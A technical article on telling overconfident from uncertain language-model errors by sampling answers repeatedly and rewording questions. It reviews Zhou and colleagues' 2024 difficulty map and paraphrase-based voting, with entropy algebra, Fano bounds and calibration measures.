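# Telling overconfidence from uncertainty in language model answers by rewording the question

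## Solve rate, answer entropy and two ways of being wrong

A language model can get a question wrong in two ways. It may give the same wrong answer nearly every time, which is a sign of overconfidence, or it may give a different answer on each attempt and occasionally get the right one by luck, which is a sign of uncertainty. Telling the two apart takes many answers, so the method is to ask the model the same question dozens of times and count the answers, then reword the question without changing its meaning and count again. Each count is summarised by the share of answers that are correct and the entropy of the answers, which measures how scattered they are.

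A user who doesn't know the right answer can still notice a warning sign if asking again produces different answers, but there is no such sign when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Why the answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. One early draw can change the rest of the working, so two runs on the same question may end in different answers.

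A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the formula that Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, use, the software divides every score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before converting it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, whose scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at temperature $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$ and 62% at $T = 2$. At $T = 0$ the model always picks it.

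A temperature of zero should therefore give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a result. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

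The scatter in a model's answers depends partly on the sampling temperature, so comparing scatter between two experiments that used different temperatures doesn't mean much. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that raising the temperature made the answers of OPT, an older family of models, more diverse and less accurate on trivia questions. Wu and colleagues sampled the newer Qwen3-4B on five reasoning benchmarks and found that its average accuracy barely changed with temperature. How much temperature affects accuracy seems to depend on the model and the task.

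### Extracting, counting and voting

Models usually write out their working before they answer, and the wording varies between runs, so researchers have to extract the final answer from each run before they can count answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted their models to finish with "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after that phrase. Two runs that reason differently but both end in 18 then count as giving the same answer.

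The answers then need tidying before they can be compared. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) strip spaces, commas, formatting marks and a trailing full stop. Without this step, a model that writes "1,200" in half its runs and "1200" in the other half would appear to give two different answers. Runs that yield no answer need a rule too. Bao and colleagues discard them when they compute entropy, but when they compare answers across rewordings they keep them and count them as disagreeing with everything. The choice of rule can matter a lot. If ten runs out of twenty are right and the other ten break off unfinished, the share of correct answers is 100% if the unfinished runs are discarded and 50% if they are kept.

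The simplest way to use the counted answers is to take a vote. Wang and colleagues introduced this method as self-consistency, which samples many lines of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The intuition, as given in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that several routes can lead to the one correct answer, while faulty reasoning tends to produce different errors. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5% right when it always chose the most likely token, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples.

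Three quantities describe the count for one wording of a question.

**Solve rate** is the share of samples that are correct. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured it with 40 samples at a temperature of 0.7. If the solve rate is above 50%, a vote that picks the most common answer is certain to be right. Below 50%, the vote may still be right if the errors are spread across different answers. For example, a right answer with 30% of the samples wins if each wrong answer has only 10%.

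**Majority share** is the share of samples that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Despite the name, it can be less than half. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a confidence score. Wang and colleagues had already found that it correlates with accuracy on GSM8K.

**Answer entropy** takes in the whole distribution of answers. If $p_a$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$, then

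$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when all $n$ samples agree and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when they all differ. $e^H$ is easier to interpret, as it is the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy.

### Two questions with a solve rate of 5%

Suppose we sample 20 answers to each of two questions, and exactly one answer to each is correct, so the solve rate is 5% on both. The 19 wrong answers are all the same for the first question, which we call the stuck question, and all different for the second, the scattered question.

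For the stuck question the sum has two terms:

$$H = -(0.05 \ln 0.05 + 0.95 \ln 0.95) \approx 0.150 + 0.049 \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}$$

For the scattered question it has twenty equal ones:

$$H = -20 \times 0.05 \ln 0.05 = \ln 20 \approx 3.00 \text{ nats}$$

| Question | Solve rate | Majority share | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck: 1 right, 19 the same wrong answer | 5% | 95% | 0.20 |
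| Scattered: 1 right, 19 different wrong answers | 5% | 5% | 3.00 |
| Nearly solved: 19 right, 1 wrong | 95% | 95% | 0.20 |

The stuck question is an overconfident error, and the scattered one is an uncertain guess. Voting fails on both. More samples make the wrong answer more certain to win on the stuck question. The vote on the scattered question is a twenty-way tie, so the answer depends on how the tie is broken.

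Real models produce both patterns. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a multiple-choice item that asks whether two statements about cyclic groups are true, and both are. The model chose the correct option in 5% of samples and the same wrong option in the other 95%, so the solve rate and entropy match those of the stuck question. On a GSM8K word problem, the same model was also right 5% of the time, but its most common answer made up only 20% of samples. With the correct answer at 5% and no other answer above 20%, the entropy must be at least 1.7 nats.

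Solve rate requires an answer key. Entropy and majority share do not, so they also work for questions that nobody has yet answered. But they cannot distinguish a question the model nearly always gets right from one it nearly always gets wrong in the same way, as the third row of the table shows. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" on the stuck question would leave its entropy at 0.20.

### Three kinds of entropy

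The literature uses the word "entropy" for several things, and results about one do not carry over to another.

Answer entropy, as above, treats each distinct final answer as its own category. That works for numbers and multiple-choice letters.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. The method groups answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats if these count as three answers, and 0.33 nats if the two Paris answers are merged. A smaller model does the grouping by checking whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question, and it can make mistakes.

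Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, which Wu and colleagues average over all the tokens in a response. It measures uncertainty about what to write next rather than about the final answer, so a model that splits its probability between "so" and "thus" at every step has some token entropy even if every run ends in the same number.

### Calibration and ranking

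A confidence score can come from majority share, low entropy or the model's own statement. Any such score can be good in two separate senses, which researchers often confuse.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the definition that a fraction $p$ of the answers given with confidence $p$ should be correct. The paper points out that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. However, its confidence does not help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

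The measure for that second job is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The model that always reports 0.7 also scores 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. A model that reports 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it is very overconfident. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no rescaling that preserves the order can change it, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes.

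Papers often report AUROC as calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) heads its results "Calibration (AUROC)", so its finding that paraphrasing improves calibration is actually about ranking. Del and colleagues distinguish the two and deliberately choose AUROC, partly because majority share is coarse when samples are few. With two samples it can only be 50% or 100%, and it would be odd to read either as a probability.

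Good ranking is hard to achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and put typical AUROC values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of its correct ones.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so the stuck question alone does not prove that a model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model has a majority share of 95% on each of a hundred questions, and the majority answer is right on 95 of them. Its confidence then matches its accuracy, and the stuck question may be one of the five it got wrong. Testing calibration therefore takes many questions. Researchers usually sort them into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins to get the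 expected calibration error.

### Why reword the question

If all twenty runs use the same wording and agree on a wrong answer, the cause could be a gap in what the model has learned or the phrasing of the question, and repeated sampling can't show which. Rewording the question helps because, as Cox and colleagues argue, the answer depends on the question's meaning, not its wording. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" have the same answer. Rewording should leave the correct answer unchanged, so if the solve rate or the entropy changes, the cause must be the model's sensitivity to wording, chance, or a paraphrase that altered the question. Zhou and colleagues drew these changes as arrows on their difficulty map, which plots solve rate against answer entropy.

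Rewording a problem can change a model's answer from wrong to right. Bao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a problem that states $\sqrt{x+2} = 2$ and asks for $(x+2)^2$, and the model chose a wrong option. When they presented the problem in seven other forms, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation, it chose the right option every time.

If a model's true solve rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 16. A rise from 50% to 65% after a rewording could therefore be due to chance.

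Faulty paraphrases are harder to deal with, since another model usually writes them. Bao and colleagues have a model compare each rewording with its original and reject it if any fact, condition or value has changed. Zhou and colleagues' data include a paraphrase that this check should catch. In the original problem, Howie buys two cupcakes each for himself, his teacher and 25 classmates, 54 in all. GPT-3.5-turbo solved it in 80% of samples. The paraphrase left out that each person gets two cupcakes. The solve rate fell to 25%, and the most common answer became 27, one cupcake per person. Because 27 is a defensible answer to the new text, the fall is poor evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

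## The 2024 study that mapped reworded maths problems

The difficulty map comes from a paper that Zhou and colleagues posted in April 2024 and presented that June at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They wanted to know what makes a maths problem hard for a language model. Every problem has content, which is the quantities and relationships that determine its answer, and a surface form, which is the words and sentence order used to express it. Content should matter far more than surface form, and the researchers tested whether it does.

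The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. All three date from 2023 and newer models have long surpassed them, so the paper's numbers are a poor guide to how often a current model gets a problem wrong because of its wording. The method works with any model that can answer the same question many times.

### Two solve rates for each problem

The first experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase each problem, then answer the original and the paraphrase 40 times each at a temperature of 0.7. They then compared the two solve rates.

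Using the same model to paraphrase the problems and solve them avoids giving it outside help. A stronger model might clarify a confusing sentence while paraphrasing it, making the problem easier for the weaker model to solve. The drawback is that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes wrote faulty paraphrases, such as the one that left out the second cupcake, and the procedure had no step to catch them.

Zhou and colleagues report that 11.7% of the paraphrases raised the solve rate by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. Sampling noise can't explain most of these changes. With 40 samples of each version, the difference between two estimates of the same solve rate has a standard error of at most 11 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 25 points for at most about one paraphrase in 40. The researchers saw a gap that large for about one in four.

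Accuracy rose when the researchers took a vote among the answers to several random paraphrases of a problem, even though rewording caused slightly more large falls in accuracy than large rises. That imbalance makes replacing a problem with a single random paraphrase seem more likely to hurt than help, and the researchers drew the difficulty map to explain why voting helped.

### The corners of the map

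The map covers GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K. Each black dot is one paraphrase, with its solve rate on the vertical axis and its answer entropy on the horizontal axis. The entropy axis runs from 0 to 4 and isn't labelled with a unit. The unit is probably nats, since the maximum entropy for 40 samples is $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$ nats, which fits on the axis, or 5.3 bits, which would not fit.

The top left corner is ideal, with a high solve rate and low entropy. Overconfident errors lie in the bottom left corner, where both are low. Uncertain guesses lie in the bottom right, where the solve rate is low and the entropy is high. The dots fill a rough triangle with no top right corner, because answers that are nearly all correct can't also be widely scattered.

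Arrows run from each original problem to its paraphrase, and the researchers sort them into three kinds, each with its own panel. In the first kind, improvement, the paraphrase has the higher solve rate, and most arrows point to the top left corner. In the other two, the solve rate falls, and the arrows point towards either the bottom left corner (overconfidence) or the bottom right (uncertainty). According to the text, far more of these arrows point towards the bottom right than the bottom left.

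The April 2024 preprint is inconsistent about which panel shows which kind of fall. The caption and panel titles label (b) as overconfidence and (c) as uncertainty. The body text reverses them, placing the arrows to the bottom right in (b) and the arrows to the bottom left in (c). A reader who combined the caption's labels with the text's comparison of (b) and (c) would conclude that most bad paraphrases made the model overconfident, which is the opposite of what the authors argue. Their explanation of voting only makes sense if uncertain falls are more common, so the mistake is probably in the text's panel letters. It is safer to define each kind of fall by the corner its arrows point to than by panel letter.

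The paper gives no counts for the three kinds of arrow, so "far outnumber" could mean three to one or twenty to one. It also gives no thresholds for classifying them. Suppose a paraphrase lowers the solve rate from 90% to 60%. The arrow must point down and to the right, because even the least scattered set of answers at 60% has more entropy than the most scattered set of 40 answers at 90%. But the paraphrase is still well above both bottom corners, and a vote on it would still give the right answer, so it would be odd to call this an uncertain guess. Anyone who reuses the map has to choose cut-offs and report them.

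The map also covers only one model and one dataset, and a problem's position may be quite different for another model. Zhou and colleagues ranked the original problems by solve rate for each of their three models and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Across four sets of maths problems, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.65. Problems that were hard for one model were therefore hard for the others to some extent, but a map for GPT-3.5-turbo would be an unreliable way to find the problems that LLaMA-2 gets wrong.

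*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which came out a month earlier, had already used entropy across paraphrases to measure consistency. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, the model under test answered each paraphrase once, and the entropy was calculated from the ten answers. In the paper's example, seven answers of A, two of B and one of C give an entropy of 1.16 bits (0.80 nats). With only one answer per paraphrase, the same split could come from a model that is unsure on every wording, or from a model that is sure each time but changes its answer with the wording. Taking 40 samples of each wording separates these cases, and plotting entropy against solve rate also shows whether the model is sure of the right answer or a wrong one.

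### Why scattered errors lose a vote

The voting method in the 2024 paper is called Self-Consistency-over-Paraphrases, or SCoP. Ordinary self-consistency takes all its samples from the original wording. SCoP has the model write $K$ paraphrases, divides the same total number of samples equally among them, and returns the most common answer overall. Because the total is the same, any improvement cannot come from taking more samples.

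If $p_k(a)$ is the share of samples for paraphrase $k$ that give answer $a$, the answer's share of the whole vote is the average

$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(a)$$

and the answer with the largest average wins. A paraphrase that puts 90% of its samples on one answer adds a lot to that answer's average. If a paraphrase spreads its samples over many answers, it adds only a little to each. Zhou and colleagues argue that good paraphrases concentrate the samples on the right answer while bad ones mostly scatter them, so the good paraphrases have more influence on the result, even though they are no more common.

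Suppose a problem has four wordings and the model answers each one 10 times. It is right 9 times on the first wording but only twice on each of the other three, and the 8 wrong answers within each of those three are all different. The right answer gets 9 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 15 of the 40 votes. Even if the same 8 wrong answers turn up for all three wordings, each gets only 3 votes from them, plus perhaps 1 from the first wording. The right answer wins easily with less than half of the votes.

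Now suppose that on each of the three bad wordings the model is right once and gives the same wrong answer 9 times. The right answer gets 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 votes and the wrong answer gets 27, so the wrong answer wins.

The vote fails because the entropy on the bad wordings falls from about 2.16 nats in the first version of the example to 0.33 in the second. The solve rate on those wordings also drops, from 20% to 10%, but that alone wouldn't make the vote fail. If the model had been right once and given 9 different wrong answers on each bad wording, the right answer would still have won with 12 votes.

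The model might instead settle on a different wrong answer for each of the three bad wordings. All three would still be overconfident errors and sit in the same place on the map, but the right answer would win.

| The model's answers to each of the three bad wordings | Entropy of each bad wording | Votes for the right answer | Most votes for a wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 8 different wrong answers | 2.16 | 15 | 3 | Right |
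| 1 right, 9 the same, and all three wordings share the wrong answer | 0.33 | 12 | 27 | Wrong |
| 1 right, 9 the same, but each wording has its own wrong answer | 0.33 | 12 | 9 | Right |

(The table assumes that the one wrong answer to the first wording doesn't turn up anywhere else.)

So an overconfident error is only dangerous to the vote if several wordings lead to the same wrong answer. Entropy doesn't depend on what the answers are, so the only way to tell whether two neighbouring dots in the bottom left corner represent the same mistake is to check the answers.

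The example also shows why the vote across paraphrases may not be needed, since a vote on just one of the scattered wordings would still give the right answer, by 2 votes to 1. But with so few samples, that lead could easily disappear if the model answered again. Pooling the answers across paraphrases widens it to 15 to 3.

### The voting results

Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of writing the paraphrases. In the naive method, they asked the model for a paraphrase and accepted whatever it wrote. In the guided method, they first showed the model eight examples of successful paraphrases. They found these examples by having the model paraphrase training problems with known answers and looking for paraphrases that raised the solve rate by at least 30 points.

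GPT-3.5-turbo got 76.3% of 300 randomly chosen GSM8K problems right with plain voting, which draws all 40 samples from the original wording. The table shows its accuracy when the 40 samples came from paraphrases instead.

| Paraphrases | Samples for each | Naive | Guided by examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 72.2% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 76.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 5 | 79.3% | 80.2% |

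With one naive paraphrase, accuracy fell to about 4 points below plain voting, which fits the histogram, where large falls outnumber large rises. With eight, it rose to 3 points above plain voting. The eight paraphrases come from the same prompt as the single one, so they should be no better on average, and the 7-point gain must come mainly from combining them. A single guided paraphrase already beats plain voting, and going from two to eight adds nothing, which suggests that most of the advantage of guided paraphrases comes from better wording.

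The gain from naive paraphrases fits the authors' explanation but doesn't prove it. Voting across wordings also helps if the model is overconfident on each bad wording and makes a different mistake each time, as in the last row of the four-wording table. Counts of the arrows towards each bottom corner would help show how much each explanation contributes, but the paper doesn't give them.

A gain of 3 points on 300 problems is also only 9 problems, which could be chance. Paraphrasing could produce that gain by fixing 20 problems and breaking 11 others, and 31 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The more convincing evidence is that eight naive paraphrases beat plain voting for both GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA-2 on all four sets of problems: GSM8K, AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), MATH (competition problems) and the maths questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test.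 Much of the gain came from problems that the model had originally solved at most half the time.

LLaMA-2's accuracy on MATH rose from 10.5% with plain voting to 24.6% with a single naive paraphrase, while in the other seven combinations a single naive paraphrase lowered accuracy. Combining good and bad wordings can't explain this rise, because only one wording was used. The paper doesn't explain it either, so it would be unwise to treat LLaMA-2's large gains on MATH as typical of voting across paraphrases.

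Guided paraphrasing has an unfair advantage over plain voting because the researchers needed an answer key to choose the examples, so they ran a second comparison in which both methods also got four worked solutions. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K was 80.0% with plain voting and 82.0% with eight guided paraphrases. GPT-4 scored 98.0% with either method on 100 problems, which left almost no room for improvement.

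The researchers also had GPT-4 write the naive paraphrases for the weaker models. On 100 GSM8K problems, this raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 78% to 84% and LLaMA-2's from 61% to 69%, compared with using each model's own paraphrases. On MMLU, it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy but lowered LLaMA-2's from 37% to 34%. GPT-4 may have written clearer problems, or it may have done some of the reasoning while rewriting them, and the accuracy figures alone don't show which.

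### Rewording compared with a higher temperature

Sampling answers across several wordings makes them more varied, but so does raising the temperature. If paraphrasing helped only by adding variety, plain voting at a higher temperature should do as well. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo on a quarter of the MMLU and AQuA questions.

| Temperature | MMLU accuracy | AQuA accuracy |
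|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 49% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 64% |

Raising the temperature didn't help, and there is no sign that it could replace paraphrasing. The test was small, though, with about 64 questions (a quarter of AQuA's 254 test questions), and the fall at temperature 1.0 amounts to two or three of them. It also left out GSM8K, the dataset behind the map.

A plausible reason for the difference is that rewording the question can change which next token is most likely, while raising the temperature cannot.

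*Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to find where a solution goes wrong. A model first solves the original problem, choosing the most likely token at every step. The method then puts a paraphrase of the problem in front of the finished solution and looks for points where the model would now choose a different token. In a problem about points in a card game, the model had written "subtracting" at one such point, and replacing it with "winning" led to the correct answer. The researchers repeated this on 100 GSM8K problems with faulty solutions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. Replacing the tokens found with paraphrases improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

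Shi and colleagues also found that reasoning that leads to a correct answer tends to reach the same answer when the question is paraphrased. This supports half of the 2024 study's argument, that correct answers stay the same across wordings. The other half, that bad wordings mostly produce many different answers, needs separate evidence.

### Newer models

Later work suggests that rewording helps strong models much less. Han, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, tested five models from 2024 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They put the original and up to five paraphrases into a single prompt and asked for one solution, so their experiment tests the effect of rewording but not of voting. Paraphrases raised Llama 3.1-8B's score by at most 9.73 points, from 35.4%, and Qwen 2.5-72B's by at most 0.07 points, from 77.2%. With the five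 types of paraphrase that had worked best for the Llama model, Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly worse than with no paraphrases, whether it got one or five.

Part of Llama's gain may come from help with the reasoning rather than from the change in wording. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and one of the five types broke the problem into steps, which could help a small model a lot. But Qwen's near-zero result is hard to dismiss, because Qwen had the same help.

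Other researchers extended the vote beyond paraphrases. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) pools answers across different wordings, different orders of the worked examples and up to 11 languages, using open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The method follows the same logic as SCoP and, like SCoP, fails if every variation leads to the same mistake.

That weakness may matter more for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same model with and without a reasoning chain, using the same prompt and sampling settings. On MATH-500, the model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without. Some of that drop could come from more correct answers, since all correct answers to a problem count as one. But if reasoning also makes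 the wrong answers less varied, bad wordings would scatter the votes less than they did for GPT-3.5-turbo, and a shared wrong answer would win more often. Redrawing the 2024 map for a reasoning model and counting the arrows towards each bottom corner would test this.

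## Mathematical analysis of what the two numbers can separate

The two axes of the difficulty map, solve rate and entropy, are not independent, because the entropy includes correct answers as well as wrong ones. When the solve rate changes, the entropy usually changes too, even if the wrong answers are as scattered as before. Some algebra separates the two effects, explains the shape of the map, and shows why some ways of labelling its arrows are incorrect.

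### Splitting the entropy into two parts

Let $p$ be the solve rate. Among the wrong samples alone, let $q_j$ be the fraction that give wrong answer $j$. These fractions add up to 1, and wrong answer $j$ has a share $(1-p)q_j$ of all the samples. The wrong-answer spread is the entropy of the fractions:

$$W = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$$

Putting the shares into the formula for answer entropy gives

$$H = -p \ln p - \sum_j (1-p)q_j \ln\big[(1-p)q_j\big]$$

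The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so every term in the sum splits in two. Since the $q_j$ add up to 1, this becomes

$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) - (1-p)\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$$

The first two terms are the entropy of the split between right and wrong, usually written $h(p)$. The last sum, with its minus sign, is $W$. Therefore

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)W$$

The uncertainty about one of the model's answers has up to two parts. The first is whether the answer is right, which $h(p)$ measures. If it is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens in a fraction $1-p$ of samples, $W$ measures the remaining uncertainty about which wrong answer it is.

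The stuck and scattered questions both have a solve rate of 5%, so $h(p)$ is 0.20 nats for both and their totals differ only because of $W$. The stuck question has only one wrong answer, so $W = 0$ and the total is 0.20. The scattered question has 19 different wrong answers, so $W = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$ and the total is $0.20 + 0.95 \times 2.94 \approx 3.00$.

The other part, $h(p)$, is zero at solve rates of 0% and 100% and peaks at 50%, where it equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. It is symmetric, so a solve rate of 10% contributes the same 0.325 nats as a solve rate of 90%. That symmetry causes most of the labelling problems below.

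### Why the map is a triangle

Suppose a question has $M$ possible answers, of which $M-1$ are wrong. The wrong-answer spread is smallest when every wrong sample agrees, which makes it zero, and largest when the wrong samples are equally divided among all the wrong answers, which makes it $\ln(M-1)$. So

$$h(p) \le H \le h(p) + (1-p)\ln(M-1)$$

At any solve rate, a dot must lie between these two values. The distance between them is $(1-p)\ln(M-1)$, which shrinks linearly from $\ln(M-1)$ at the bottom of the map to zero at the top. Any model's dots would therefore fit inside the rough triangle that Zhou and colleagues saw, because its outline follows from the definitions of the two axes.

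The left edge of the triangle is curved. A model that is right half the time must split its samples between at least two answers, so its entropy is at least 0.69 nats, and no such model can fall to the left of that value.

Answers to GSM8K problems can be any number, so $M$ is huge and the number of samples limits the entropy instead. With $n$ samples, the wrong answers are most scattered when all $n(1-p)$ of them differ. Substituting $W = \ln[n(1-p)]$ gives a maximum entropy of $(1-p)\ln n - p\ln p$. The table gives the limits in nats.

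| Solve rate | Lowest possible entropy | Highest with four options | Highest with free answers and 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.24 | 2.19 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 | 3.11 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.31 | 3.55 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.10 | 3.69 |

The limits keep the dots inside the triangle but don't guarantee that they spread across it. If a model always settled on a single wrong answer, all its dots would be on the left edge. So it is informative that GPT-3.5-turbo's dots reach both bottom corners.

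The right-hand corner also moves with the number of samples. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, a 2026 paper that measures how consistently models respond, the maximum entropy is about 1.61 nats, or $\ln 5$, which corresponds to five runs. An entropy of 1.6 would be nearly complete scatter there but only moderate scatter on a 40-sample map. A cut-off for "high entropy" therefore can't carry over between studies that take different numbers of samples.

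The upper limit is a special case of Fano's inequality, a result in information theory that, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), Robert Fano proposed in 1952. It concerns someone who tries to guess an unknown quantity $V$ and makes the guess $\hat V$, which is wrong with probability $P_e$. The uncertainty that remains about $V$ once the guess is known satisfies

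$$H(V \mid \hat V) \le h(P_e) + P_e \ln(M-1)$$

To apply Fano's inequality to the map, let $V$ be the model's sampled answer and let the guess always be the correct answer. The guess differs from $V$ exactly when the model is wrong, so $P_e = 1-p$. Because the guess never changes, it gives no information about $V$, and the left-hand side is $H$. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality*, explain the inequality with the same two steps as above, asking first whether the guess is right and, if it isn't, which of the other $M-1$ values is the true one.

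When entropy is high, Fano's inequality limits how many of the sampled answers can be correct, even without an answer key. If 40 samples have an entropy of 3 nats, at most 11 can be correct, because 12 correct answers and 28 different wrong ones would have an entropy of only 2.94 nats.

Low entropy is much less useful, because it guarantees that one answer dominates but that answer can be wrong. The majority share is always at least $e^{-H}$, so an entropy of 0.2 nats means that at least 82% of the samples agree. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 78 cases in which the models' answers were highly concentrated and the most common one was wrong. Diffusion models refine a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it token by token. In 98.7% of these cases all 20 runs agreed, which puts them exactly in the bottom left corner,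 with a solve rate and an entropy of zero. They made up 13.4% of all the incorrect results.

### Two ways to label a fall

The 2024 study sorts falls in solve rate by the corner that the arrow points to, which could mean either of two rules. Under the endpoint rule, a fall is overconfidence if the arrow ends in the bottom left and uncertainty if it ends in the bottom right. Under the direction rule, a fall is overconfidence if the arrow points left, meaning entropy went down, and uncertainty if it points right, meaning entropy went up. The direction rule needs no cut-offs, but the two rules often disagree.

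| Original wording | Paraphrase | Change in entropy | Direction rule | Endpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% right | 10% right, 90% on one wrong answer | 0 to 0.325 | Uncertainty | Overconfidence |
| 90% right, 10% on one wrong answer | 10% right, 90% on one wrong answer | 0.325 to 0.325 | No label | Overconfidence |
| 6 of 20 right, 14 different wrong answers | 2 of 20 right, 9 wrong answers given twice each | 2.46 to 2.30 | Overconfidence | Uncertainty |

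In the top row, the model always answers the original question correctly but gives the same wrong answer to the paraphrase in nine samples out of ten. This is a very clear overconfident error, yet entropy rises by 0.325 nats because it started at zero, its minimum. In the middle row, the right and wrong answers swap frequencies, so the model goes from usually right to usually wrong while entropy stays the same, and the arrow points straight down.

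The bottom row has the opposite problem. The paraphrase produces ten answers with two samples each, so the model is plainly guessing. But the entropy still falls, because the original wording produced 15 different answers.

The direction rule is biased toward "uncertainty" for any question that the model originally solved nearly every time. If the original solve rate was 100%, entropy can't fall. If it was 90% and all the wrong samples gave the same answer, a drop in the solve rate lowers entropy only if the new rate is below 10%, because every solve rate between 10% and 90% has a larger $h(p)$. A paraphrase that lowered the solve rate from 90% to 15%, with the other 85% of samples on one wrong answer, would therefore count as "uncertainty".

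This matters for the 2024 study's claim that falls towards uncertainty far outnumber falls towards overconfidence. GPT-3.5-turbo solved about 69% of the GSM8K problems in more than half of its samples, so many falls probably began high on the map. Sorting the arrows by direction would create part of the imbalance, whereas an imbalance found by sorting them by endpoint would be evidence about how the model fails. The paper doesn't specify which rule the researchers used.

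The printed examples do fit the paper's account. In each of the four falls in solve rate, the leading wrong answer has between 25% and 40% of the samples. On a multiple-choice problem about hat pins, the solve rate fell from 90% to 35%, with 40% on the leading wrong option. The remaining 25% must lie on the other two options, which puts the entropy between 1.08 and 1.25 nats. The maximum for four options at that solve rate is 1.36 nats, so this fall would be classified as uncertainty under both rules. But four hand-picked examples can't establish how common each kind of fall is.

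The endpoint rule is the better of the two, but it doesn't account for where the arrow started. If a question already had 90% of its samples on one wrong answer and a paraphrase raises that to 95%, the rule labels the change as overconfidence, although the paraphrase barely changed the answers. A sensible version would also require the solve rate to fall by more than sampling error is likely to explain.

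### Improvements that raise the entropy

Zhou and colleagues describe good paraphrases as ones that sharpen the distribution of answers, but in one of their examples, the question about cyclic groups, rewording flattened it. The solve rate rose from 5% to 50%, and the correct option, A, received the most votes.

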